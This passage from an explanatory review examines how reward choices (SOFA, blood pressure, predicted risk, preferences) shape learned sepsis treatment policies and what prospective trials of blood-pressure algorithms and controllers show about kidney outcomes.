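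Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients but report results only for the one they chose, so the study can't show how the reward affected the doses. The learned policy used vasopressors sparingly, as the doctors had, except in patients with SOFA scores above 15, for whom there was little data. Raghu and colleagues warn that their estimates of the policy's value may be unreliable. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, a companion paper by the same group, estimated that a learned policy could lower hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points, but that figure also comes from past records.

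### When treatment changes the score directly

Because SOFA counts the vasopressor dose and urine output, treatment can change this reward directly. For the woman with pneumonia at three in the afternoon, a low dose of norepinephrine would raise her circulation score on the original 1996 scale from 1 to 3, which would lower Raghu and colleagues' reward by 0.25. A fluid bolus that lifted her MAP to 70 would lower the score to 0 and raise the reward by 0.125. The reward therefore favours fluid by 0.375, which is equivalent to a 1.25 percentage point change in the risk of death.

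Urine output works in a similar way. A patient who passes less than 500 ml a day gets at least 3 of the 4 kidney points in the SOFA score, whatever her creatinine. At 20 ml an hour, she passes 480 ml a day. If fluids raised her output to just over 500 ml and her creatinine was normal, her score would fall by 3 points, even if her kidneys filtered no better.

Laboratories measure lactate only when a doctor orders the test, so researchers often carry the last value forward until the next one arrives. The whole change then appears in a single step, and the system may attribute it to whatever dose the patient received in that step.

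Despite these weaknesses, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept Raghu and colleagues' coefficients unchanged in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. They trained a language model to recommend doses, using 20,092 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and a simulator that predicts how a patient will respond. They also subtracted 10 points for breaking sepsis guidelines, which in their version include giving at least 30 ml/kg of fluid in the first three hours.

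That penalty is a third of the gap between the rewards for survival and death, so before later scaling and clipping, skipping the fluid counts as much as a 33 percentage point increase in the risk of dying. The adult fluid trials don't support a penalty that large.

On 725 held-out stays, the trained model followed the guideline rules 98% of the time, compared with 95% for doctors, as expected given that training penalised it for breaking them. Wu and colleagues also counted unsafe doses using two rules not used in training, and found fewer from the model than from doctors (0.22% against 0.54%). One rule covers too little treatment when MAP is below 55 and the other covers a high vasopressor dose when MAP is above 95, so neither would detect excessive fluid.

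Their analysis of failures is more informative. General-purpose language models given the same simulator without the extra training often chose whatever raised MAP soonest and did not account for the later risks of too much vasopressor or fluid. In a sample of 241 stays checked by clinicians, three such models chose excessive doses in 7% to 10% of stays. These models had not been rewarded for MAP, so a forecast of the next few hours seems to have been enough to make them favor short-term improvement.

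### Penalising low pressure

*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) is the most direct test of a blood pressure reward. It compares two systems trained on 20,496 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The first system's reward depended only on survival at 90 days. The second system also lost points whenever the patient's mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg.

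In patients with low blood pressure, the second system recommended less fluid and more often recommended aggressive doses of vasopressor. This makes sense because a bolus raises MAP only briefly, while the effect of a vasopressor lasts as long as the infusion runs. A penalty for low pressure over a whole stay would therefore do little to favor the bolus.

So a MAP reward may produce a policy that departs from what doctors do and gives the vasopressor overdoses that Gottesman and colleagues warned of. But a higher dose is not necessarily an overdose, since heavier vasopressor use in CLASSIC and CLOVERS did not clearly change mortality.

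### Rewarding a fall in predicted risk

In a second version of their system, Liu and colleagues used a broader short-term measure, the predicted risk of death. They trained a separate model to predict this risk from each patient's current measurements. They kept the reward of plus 1 for survival and minus 1 for death, and added a reward at each step equal to the fall in predicted risk. The predictions depended most on level of consciousness, urea (a waste product that the kidneys clear), bilirubin and lactate, and were better than SOFA at separating patients who died from those who survived.

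| | Survival only | Survival plus predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fluid recommended per four hours | 485 ml | 419 ml |
| Doctors' doses that the system judged clearly worse than its own | 69.9% | 64.0% |

The reduction in fluid is 14%, or about 400 ml a day. It came partly from patients who did not have sepsis at the time, and partly from recommending the largest volumes less often for patients who did. Vasopressor use also became less frequent in sepsis and septic shock, whereas Drudi and colleagues' MAP penalty increased the use of aggressive doses. Adding a short-term reward can therefore push treatment in either direction, depending on which measurements the designer rewards.

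Liu and colleagues point out that the second system's recommendations matched doctors' doses more often, and suggest that the goals set for it may be closer to doctors' own. That is possible, but its recommendations still differed from nearly two thirds of doctors' doses.

Proper shaping would not have changed the best doses. Here, ignoring discounting, the step rewards add up to the patient's first predicted risk minus her last one before discharge or death. Nothing cancels that last value, so it acts as a bonus for a low final predicted risk. A patient whose final predicted risk is 10% rather than 30% gains 0.2 points, as much as she would from a 10 percentage point lower risk of actually dying. This bonus may explain some of the change in fluid, and noise in the estimates may explain some of the rest.

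Neither of these systems copied doctors' habit of giving boluses, but neither could have done so fully, because they work in four-hour steps. Over four hours, a 500 ml bolus given in 15 minutes looks the same as a drip of 125 ml an hour. The studies can therefore show how much fluid a policy gives, but not whether it gives fluid quickly in response to a low reading.

### Why scores from different rewards can't be compared

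Drudi and colleagues conclude that the MAP penalty helped the system learn a better policy. The lower confidence limit on the policy's estimated value was 88.64 with the penalty and 86.01 without it. Comparing such values is generally invalid because each is calculated with a different reward function.

The earlier example of an invented patient shows why. Suppose policy A never gives boluses, while policy B gives them repeatedly. Under policy A, 80% of patients survive and MAP is on target in 50% of the 18 steps. Under policy B, 79% survive and MAP is on target in 80% of the steps. The reward is +15 points for survival and −15 for death.

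| | Scored on survival only | Scored on survival plus 0.1 for each step on target |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Policy B | 8.7 | 10.1 |

If the developers train A for survival and B for the mixture, and score each by its own reward, they will report 9.0 for A and 10.1 for B. Policy B looks clearly better, yet it leads to ten more deaths per 1,000 patients than A. Scoring A by the mixture would raise its score by 0.9 points without changing any patient's treatment. Scoring both policies by the same reward makes the comparison meaningful, but which policy wins then depends on the reward chosen.

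Drudi and colleagues' comparison is partly defensible, because their extra term could only subtract points. If everything else in the two rewards was the same, scoring the second policy on survival alone would give it at least 88.64, which is still above 86.01. But the gap is only 2.6 points, or about 1.3 percentage points of mortality if survival scored +100 and death −100, as in the AI Clinician. Both figures are also lower confidence limits, so the second could be higher merely because its estimate was less variable. And both rely on off-policy evaluation, which has produced errors much larger than this gap in sepsis.

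### Vasopressin and a reward with five parts

Some reward functions use the measurements that prompt most boluses. In 2020, Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published POPCORN, a method for learning from incomplete observations, and applied it to low blood pressure in intensive care with a reward based on MAP and urine output. Such a reward credits a bolus that raises either measurement for a few hours and ignores the fluid that remains in the body.

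A much larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), examined when to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. The reward combined death in hospital with short-term measurements (MAP, norepinephrine dose, and changes in lactate and SOFA). According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, the developers tuned it to give short-term and long-term outcomes similar importance. They trained the system on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 from 227 other American hospitals.

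| In the external test data | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (μg/kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The reward may have made this result likely. Vasopressin raises MAP and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and the reward counts both. A lower norepinephrine dose can also reduce the SOFA score, and the 1996 version of that score does not count vasopressin. Three of the reward's five parts can therefore improve when vasopressin replaces some of the norepinephrine, even if the patient is no better off.

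Kalimouttou and colleagues also found that patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when doctors acted as the rule would have (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The association was no longer statistically significant with equal weights on every part of the reward, or with two-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 weakened the association (odds ratio 0.91, 0.79 to 1.11). A real benefit of early vasopressin shouldn't depend so much on the designer's choice of weights, though these checks don't show that the rule is useless.

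Confounding could also explain the finding. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could account for it if that factor were associated with both following the rule and survival by a ratio of about 1.46. The records left out the source of infection and how soon doctors controlled it, and in septic shock either could plausibly have associations that strong.

Randomised trials give less reason for optimism. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) with vasopressin and similar drugs, and calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected. Those trials did not test the learned rule, and better timing could still matter. The OPTPRESS results weigh against a benefit, since the group with more deaths also received far more vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*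 describes a randomised trial that should help clarify the effect of timing. It compares starting the drug at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 μg/kg per minute with waiting until 0.4 μg/kg per minute.

The OVISS result for kidneys looks even better. Following the rule was associated with less than half the odds of starting renal replacement therapy (0.47, 0.46 to 0.49). But the interval is implausibly narrow, because only about 1,500 patients in the test data started the therapy after the onset of shock. With that many events, it should be roughly three times as wide. Vasopressin may well help the kidneys filter, as Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest, but this outcome also depends on when doctors decide to start the therapy, and follow-up for it lasted at most five days.

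### Rewards written by a language model

Xu and colleagues' reward combines a potential function with a penalty for each dose. They used a language model for much of the design, first to choose which measurements matter and then to write the code. The reward gives less weight to older measurements, which is a sensible way to handle stale lactate values.

The researchers generated many candidate functions and picked one by how well its scores tracked patient outcomes, fresh data and efficient treatment. As printed, the formula for the outcome measure gives credit for survival and for every step at which SOFA stays close to its value on admission, so a patient who stays at 10 would score higher than one who improves from 10 to 2. The text describes a penalty for increases in SOFA, so the formula may contain a mistake.

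For sepsis, Xu and colleagues used 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV and trained every policy with the same algorithm. Unlike Drudi and colleagues, they scored all the policies under one reward, which a different language model wrote. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward used in training | Score under the common reward | Agreement with doctors among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' own decisions) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | |
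| Survival in intensive care | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | 25.4% |
| Survival plus short-term measurements | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | 27.5% |
| SOFA only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | 27.5% |
| Potential function minus dose cost | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | 27.7% |

The new reward did best, but its interval overlaps that of the simple SOFA reward, and the differences in agreement are tiny. Xu and colleagues report that their policy scored 77.3% higher than doctors. This figure has no clinical meaning, because adding a constant to the reward would change the percentage without changing anyone's treatment.

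They also take the survival policy's poor score as evidence that survival is a bad reward, but the result doesn't support that. Their common reward measures stable physiology, so a policy trained for survival loses points because it wasn't trained to keep physiology stable. The table can't show which policy would keep more patients alive.

Policies trained on the hand-written rewards tended to recommend higher doses than the policy trained on the new reward, as one would expect when only the new reward penalizes treatment. A penalty on doses could discourage the woman's third bolus, but it could equally discourage the norepinephrine she needs at a MAP of 58, so the size of the penalty matters a great deal.

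### Learning preferences from discharge summaries

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to ask which of two patients had the better course. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, derived these judgements from doctors' discharge summaries. They used a language model to score each stay from its summary, from 1 (rapid deterioration and death) to 5 (survival with good recovery). Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another.

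The researchers then trained a reward so that patients with higher scores earned more points in total. If R is the sum of a patient's rewards over the stay, the probability that patient i did better than patient j is

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

A difference of one point between the totals corresponds to a probability of 73%. The advantage over a survival reward is that survivors can receive different scores. A patient with severe unresolved complications scores 3, and one who recovers well scores 5.

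Tan and colleagues used 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV to compare this reward with three others: survival alone, a version of the SOFA and lactate reward, and one based on NEWS2, an early warning score calculated from vital signs. They trained all the policies with the same algorithm. They then measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and tested whether patients did worse as the gap grew. They didn't compare the policies' values because each value depends on the reward used to calculate it.

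The policies' associations with death looked similar. For each standard deviation of extra distance from the recommended doses, the odds of death rose by roughly 60% with the preference reward and 65% with the survival and SOFA rewards. The preference policy had a stronger association with recovery, as the same extra distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week. It favoured minimal treatment for less ill patients, and moderate fluid with selective vasopressor use for sicker ones. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

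This method of comparison has the same flaw that Gottesman and colleagues found in the evidence for the AI Clinician, since the patients whose treatment differs most from a low-dose policy are usually the sickest. Adjusting for severity on admission removes only part of this bias. Tan and colleagues checked a policy that chose doses at random and found weak or inconsistent associations, which is somewhat reassuring. They didn't check a policy of never treating anyone, which would be a harder test. Two of their measures of recovery also count days or hours without vasopressors, so they partly measure treatment rather than health.

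The reward itself may also be confounded, because it takes the doses as inputs and is learned from patients' outcomes. It may penalise fluid only because very ill patients received the most, and the policy trained on it will then recommend less fluid. Giving less fluid might still be right, but a recommendation that arose this way would not be evidence for it.

### A benchmark with simulated patients

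Simulated patients get round one difficulty, because researchers can try any policy on them and see what happens. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built 770 such simulators, each fitted to one patient with sepsis from MIMIC-III. The reward at each moment is

−SOFA − λ × vasopressor dose

where SOFA is a smoothed version of the score without its blood clotting component. It scores circulation by the vasopressor dose alone, so the reward penalises vasopressors twice and fluid not at all.

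The simulator has the same bias. In its basic equations, fluid raises urine output, lowers lactate and improves oxygen in the blood, while vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output. A neural network then adjusts these equations to fit each patient's record. The simulated state doesn't include blood pressure or a running total of fluid. Unless the network's adjustments change this, a policy trained in the simulator would earn the most reward by giving plenty of fluid and avoiding vasopressors. Neither the reward nor the equations include pulmonary oedema, which was more common with extra fluid in ARISE FLUIDS.

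Wang and colleagues built the simulator to compare algorithms, not to guide treatment, and they acknowledge that it can't establish what would have happened under doses that patients never received. Their experiments concern timing and personalisation rather than rewards. With fixed timing, average SOFA across 70 held-out patients was 8.0 under one policy for everyone, 7.2 under policies for groups of similar patients and 6.4 under a policy trained on the patient's own simulator. The last figure is a best case, since doctors don't have a patient's full record when treatment begins.

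Letting the policies choose when to intervene lowered average SOFA slightly, but under the group and individual policies, patients also spent slightly less time with lactate below the safety limit of 4 mmol/l. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients. They still show why Wang and colleagues were right to report lactate separately, since a lower SOFA score didn't guarantee a safer course.

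Researchers could use a benchmark like this to compare rewards fairly, by training policies on several of them and scoring every policy on the same outcomes. To measure the harms of boluses, the benchmark would need to simulate fluid overload, death and lasting kidney damage.

### Kidney outcomes after discharge

None of these studies scored a policy on kidney function after patients left hospital. Drudi and colleagues followed survival to 90 days but not kidney function. In OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues counted renal replacement therapy for up to five days and had no long-term outcomes for survivors. Tan and colleagues counted dialysis only as one form of organ support in the first week.

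The preference reward comes closest to including kidney outcomes. Along with each summary, the language model received the patient's dialysis status at intensive care admission and discharge, so a survivor who still needed dialysis could score lower than one who had recovered. But many patients who leave intensive care on dialysis later come off it, and others lose kidney function without ever needing dialysis, and a discharge summary can't record either outcome.

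Xu and colleagues also tested their method on dialysis doses, using data from 857 patients in Amsterdam. One of the rewards they compared it with used estimated kidney filtration. Laboratories usually estimate filtration from creatinine, which dialysis removes from the blood, so a larger dose of dialysis would raise the estimate even if the kidneys had not recovered. To reward recovery, a developer would need creatinine measured after the patient has stopped dialysis.

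## Prospective tests of algorithms that guide blood pressure and fluids

No patient in the retrospective studies received a dose chosen by a learned policy. Simpler algorithms have guided treatment in trials, mostly during or just after operations. Few of these patients had sepsis, so they differ from the woman with pneumonia. But the trials test whether controlling blood pressure more closely leads to healthier kidneys.

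### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Anaesthetic drugs widen the blood vessels, so blood pressure often falls during an operation, and staff may not respond until it is already low. The Hypotension Prediction Index, software from Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to give them a few minutes' warning. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, it uses 23 features of the arterial pressure waveform (the shape of each pulse) to estimate how likely MAP is to drop below 65 mm Hg. In early validation studies, it predicted low pressure up to 15 minutes ahead with sensitivity and specificity above 80%.

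The index is a prediction, not a treatment policy. In most trials, staff act when it passes 80 or 85 out of 100, using a chart to help them choose fluid, a vasopressor or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The trial included 917 patients having planned abdominal operations at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Anaesthetists used the index for half of the patients and their usual methods for the rest.

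| Outcome | Index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe AKI within seven days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any AKI within seven days | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Renal replacement therapy | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The relative risk of moderate or severe AKI was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49), so using the index might nearly halve these injuries or increase them by about half.

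The researchers didn't record how long patients' pressure stayed low, or how closely anaesthetists followed the chart. The index changed treatment, since 89.1% of patients in the index group received a vasopressor or similar drug, compared with 76.9% under usual care. Fluid volumes were nearly the same in both groups. Without the pressure readings, we can't tell whether the index failed to prevent low pressure or prevented it without helping the kidneys.

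Other trials did measure it. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients, including the large trial.

| Outcome | Patients | Effect of the index (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Time with MAP below 65 | 617 | 20.5 minutes less (7.7 to 33.4) |
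| AKI | 1,310 | odds ratio 0.85 (0.64 to 1.13) |
| Complications | 1,310 | odds ratio 1.10 (0.83 to 1.46) |
| Death | 1,310 | odds ratio 0.96 (0.32 to 2.83) |

The pressure and kidney results come largely from different patients, so together they don't establish that the index prevents low pressure but doesn't protect the kidneys. The 617 patients are all those outside the large trial, which supplied 70% of the patients in the AKI analysis. The meta-analysis also rates the pressure results as being at high risk of bias, because staff knew which patients had the index.

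### Smaller trials of the index

The largest reduction in hypotension came from HYPE, a Dutch trial with 60 patients. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports a median time in hypotension of 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. Another early trial found no difference. Onderzoek met Mensen's *Does HPI with diagnostic guidance affect severity of hypotension*, the registration of a later trial, attributes this to staff often not following the protocol, because patients had less hypotension in the episodes where staff did intervene. That explanation is plausible, but staff chose when to intervene, so the comparison based on those episodes is no longer randomised.

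*Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues that randomised 150 people having lung surgery. Patients treated with the index had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure. Acute kidney injury occurred in five of 75 patients with the index (6.7%) and three of 71 without it (4.2%). One would expect this pattern if low pressure were a poor surrogate for kidney injury, but with only eight cases it could easily be chance.

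*Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, a pilot trial, provides some evidence on the other side. Patients treated with the index had less hypotension and lower blood levels of substances that signal organ damage. These substances are also surrogates, but they reflect kidney injury more directly than MAP does.

The clearest benefit to patients comes from a 2026 trial in planned caesarean sections, *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*. Among 96 women, using the index greatly reduced low blood pressure, and fewer women felt sick or vomited. Nausea follows a drop in pressure within minutes, so it is much more closely tied to the measured pressure than kidney function months later is.

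### Why the kidneys may not have benefited

Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with acute kidney injury (AKI). In *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients*, 62 of 697 patients developed AKI. The researchers measured hypotension as the depth below a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg multiplied by time, so 10 minutes at 60 mm Hg counts as 50 mm Hg × minutes. After adjustment, each additional 10 mm Hg × minutes was associated with 3% higher odds of AKI.

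Suppose this association is entirely causal, and that using the index spares a patient 20 minutes at a MAP of 60. Avoiding those 100 units should multiply her odds of AKI by 1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or 0.74. The pooled estimate from the trials is 0.85, and its interval includes both 0.74 and 1, so the trials are compatible with low pressure causing all of the associated injury or none of it.

Norepinephrine given to raise blood pressure could also cancel part of the benefit of avoiding hypotension. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and cumulative norepinephrine dose* found that low pressure and higher norepinephrine doses were independently associated with acute kidney injury (AKI). The drug may reduce blood flow to the kidneys, or the association may be due to confounding by indication, if patients already at higher risk of AKI needed more of it. The paper recommends avoiding both hypotension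 and high norepinephrine doses until trials resolve the question.

Third, the index may add little to what anaesthetists already do. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a MAP threshold predicted low pressure as well as the index did. An ordinary alarm set somewhat above 65 mmHg might therefore give the same warning.

Two trials of higher blood pressure targets during surgery make a large benefit less likely. In PRETREAT, a prediction model sorted patients by their risk of low pressure, and anaesthetists aimed for a MAP of at least 70, 80 or 90 depending on that risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports that the investigators planned to enrol 5,000 patients but stopped early for futility. After six months, average disability scores were 17.7 with these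 targets and 18.2 with routine care (lower is better). None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly.

The other trial used no algorithm. *A sub-study of the POISE-3 randomized trial* (2025) compared two strategies in 7,307 surgical patients. Under the first, doctors aimed for a MAP above 80 during the operation and stopped patients' blood pressure medicines around it, while under the second they put more weight on avoiding high pressure. AKI rates were 15.1% and 14.4%, respectively, which was not a significant difference. The sample was far larger than that of all the index trials combined, but the trial tested a higher target rather than quicker treatment of pressures below 65.

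### Controllers that hold a set pressure

A closed-loop controller goes a step further than the index, because it changes the dose itself. It reads MAP continuously and adjusts a norepinephrine pump to keep the pressure near a target that a doctor has set. Many controllers use some version of this formula:

dose = K₁e + K₂ × (sum of past e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

where e is the target minus the current MAP, and engineers choose the three constants K. For the woman with a MAP of 58 and a target of 65, e is 7. The first term responds to that gap, the second raises the dose further if the gap persists, and the third reduces overshoot as the gap closes.

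Such a controller does roughly what a learned policy would do if its reward depended only on MAP, so the trials give some idea of what happens when an algorithm corrects MAP very well.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six randomised trials with 215 patients. Controllers increased the share of time patients spent within the target range by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and reduced the share spent in hypotension by 18 points (8 to 29), or about 22 minutes over two hours. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* describes a trial after heart surgery in which pressure was low for 1.4% of the time with the controller and 12.5% when nurses adjusted the pump.

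Patients didn't clearly do better in other ways. The relative risk of a major adverse event was 0.73, but the interval, from 0.15 to 3.44, was too wide to show whether the risk rose or fell. Time in intensive care didn't differ significantly in any trial that reported it. Most of the trials lasted only a few hours, so even a real effect on the kidneys would have been hard to find.

Only one of the six trials enrolled patients with septic shock. In that 2008 trial, a controller weaned 19 patients off norepinephrine while doctors managed the drug for 20 others. The median number of days out of intensive care by day 28 was 3 with the controller and 7 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

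Fluid is harder to automate than a drug infusion, which staff can turn down, because they can't take back a bolus. One of the six trials, in 38 surgical patients, combined a norepinephrine controller with software that advised small test doses of fluid. Patients spent less time with low blood pressure, but the effect of the fluid advice can't be separated from that of the drug because of the trial's design.

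Precise control can also hide a new problem. If the woman began to bleed, a controller would raise her norepinephrine, and her MAP might stay at 65 for some time. Her pressure would look normal, so her nurse would have to notice the rising dose. This is an automated version of Kavanagh and Meyer's first danger, that correcting a number distracts clinicians from the cause of the abnormality.

### Safety checks on the AI Clinician

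Researchers working on learned sepsis policies have mostly tried to find dangerous advice before anyone follows it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include some of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* and counted how often doctors in the MIMIC-III records had created them.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | How often doctors gave it |
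|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and almost no fluid | 53.7% |
| MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres retained | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

The patients in the last row had adequate pressure and were already badly overloaded with fluid, yet doctors gave them more than 240 ml an hour in over a third of the records. Doctors were more likely to do this when urine output was low. Festor and colleagues describe this as a common response that may harm the patient without improving blood flow to the kidneys.

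The first row is less alarming than it looks because doctors tended to leave a very low MAP untreated in patients with lower SOFA scores and lower lactate. They may have accepted the low pressure because the patient seemed well, or they may have doubted the reading.

Doctors' treatment met one of the four definitions of a hazardous decision in about 2.2% of records. The original AI Clinician would have chosen such treatment 6% less often than doctors did. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained version would have chosen such treatment 12% less often than doctors did.

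A 12% reduction is modest for decisions that the researchers call obviously dangerous. If survival and death still scored +100 and −100, a 30-point penalty would equal a 15 percentage point difference in the risk of death. The algorithm could still choose a dangerous dose whenever it estimated a larger survival benefit, and the records are so confounded that this could happen often. A rule that blocks the dose or calls a doctor would be safer.

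They also report that the penalties hardly affected performance, with estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for doctors. Without discounting, a value of 99.5 implies that only one patient in 400 would die, and a value of 0 implies that half of the doctors' patients died. In the original training data, about 22% of patients died. The estimates are therefore too inaccurate to show how much the penalties affected performance.

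### How advice changes a prescription

A policy can affect patients only through what doctors do with its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* was an experiment that showed doctors the AI Clinician's suggested doses in 24 scenarios built from MIMIC-III patients. The researchers varied how far the suggestions departed from what the patients' own doctors had given. In some scenarios the suggested fluid and vasopressor doses were both similar to the real ones, and in others only one of the two was.

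This design is good because it includes advice that differs from ordinary practice. When the two agree, a doctor who prescribes the suggested dose might have chosen it anyway, so only disagreement can show whether the advice changes the prescription. The patients' treatment was long over, however, so an experiment of this kind can measure the advice's influence on doctors but not its benefit to patients.

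A trial tests a policy together with the doctors who use it, so the measured effect depends on how often and when they follow it. Suppose a policy would lower mortality by 2.5 percentage points if doctors always followed it, but they follow it for only 60% of patients, chosen more or less at random. The benefit shrinks to 1.5 points. It would shrink less if doctors overrode the policy mainly when it was wrong, but it might nearly disappear if they did so mainly when its advice was unfamiliar.

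### What each stage of testing can establish

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six stages. Later stages depend on earlier ones but don't replace them.

| Stage | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Whether the states, doses and reward make clinical sense | Choosing between MAP and survival as the reward |
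| Identification | Whether the records contain similar patients who had different treatment | Finding that only six patients received a recommended dose |
| Estimation | How well the policy would do if the assumptions hold | The AI Clinician's estimated value |
| Stress testing | Whether the result survives plausible changes | OVISS with equal weights on each part of the reward |
| Prospective study | Whether patients do better when staff use it | The trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index |
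| Monitoring after launch | Whether the benefit lasts | Tracking how often doctors override the advice |

Most published work on learned policies in acute care stops at the first four stages. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, likewise describes most of the evidence on AI for sepsis as retrospective. According to the review, AI can reasonably advise doctors at this point, but stronger evidence is needed before any system acts unsupervised.

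The prospective stage can begin with a silent trial, in which the software runs on current patients but staff don't see its advice. Researchers can then check whether measurements arrive in time, how often the policy disagrees with doctors, and whether it recommends anything alarming. For the woman with pneumonia, they would see what the policy advised at three in the afternoon, before anyone knew how she would fare. Because she received her doctor's treatment, they still couldn't tell whether the advice was right.

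Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" on which developers list each part of the reward, the evidence that links any surrogate to patients' health, and the highest stage the policy has reached. The card would be especially useful for blood pressure rewards, because developers would find it hard to fill in the evidence for the surrogate. Zhao argues that developers shouldn't rely on large negative rewards alone to prevent hazards, because gains elsewhere can offset them. The small effect of the 30-point penalty supports this.

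### How large a trial of kidney outcomes must be

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the large trial of the index, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues hoped to reduce moderate or severe AKI from 10% to 5%. The formula gives 431 patients per group for that reduction, or 958 in total after allowing for a tenth to drop out, and they randomised 958. But only 7.0% of the usual-care group had such an injury. They would have needed 633 patients per group to detect a halving from that level, and more to detect the smaller effects that most treatments have.

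An effect on dialysis is much harder to detect, because only 1.1% of these patients needed it. A treatment that prevented a quarter of those cases would lower the risk to about 0.8%. Detecting that difference would take nearly 20,000 patients in each group, and no plausible trial of the index will be that large. Edwards Lifesciences is sponsoring *HPI (Hypotension Prediction Index) Care Trial*, a heart surgery trial of about 350 patients that focuses on the duration of hypotension. Syfrah (2025) lists another trial whose main outcome is heart injury and AKI, which is more useful to patients but still covers only the early period.

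A benefit would be easier to detect in septic shock. About a quarter of the patients in the 65 trial needed renal replacement therapy. A trial would need about 700 patients per group to detect a reduction of a quarter in those cases, and about 4,600 per group to detect a reduction of a tenth. Investigators would have to fix the criteria for starting the therapy in advance, as in SEPSISPAM.

A trial that measures chronic kidney disease needs long follow-up as well as enough patients. The disease is defined by a loss of kidney function that lasts more than three months, so a blood test at discharge is too early. A test at one year would separate slow recovery from permanent damage. It would be sensible to measure cystatin C as well as creatinine, because the kidneys clear both but cystatin C depends less on muscle mass.

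Detecting a fall in lasting kidney damage from 12% to 10% requires about 3,800 survivors per group, as calculated earlier. If 85% of patients survive and 80% of survivors return for the test, investigators must enrol about 5,600 patients per group. If doctors follow the policy for only 60% of patients, the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2, and the trial must be nearly three times as large. Linking patients to dialysis registries and routine blood tests would make follow-up much cheaper, but it wouldn't reduce the number of patients needed.
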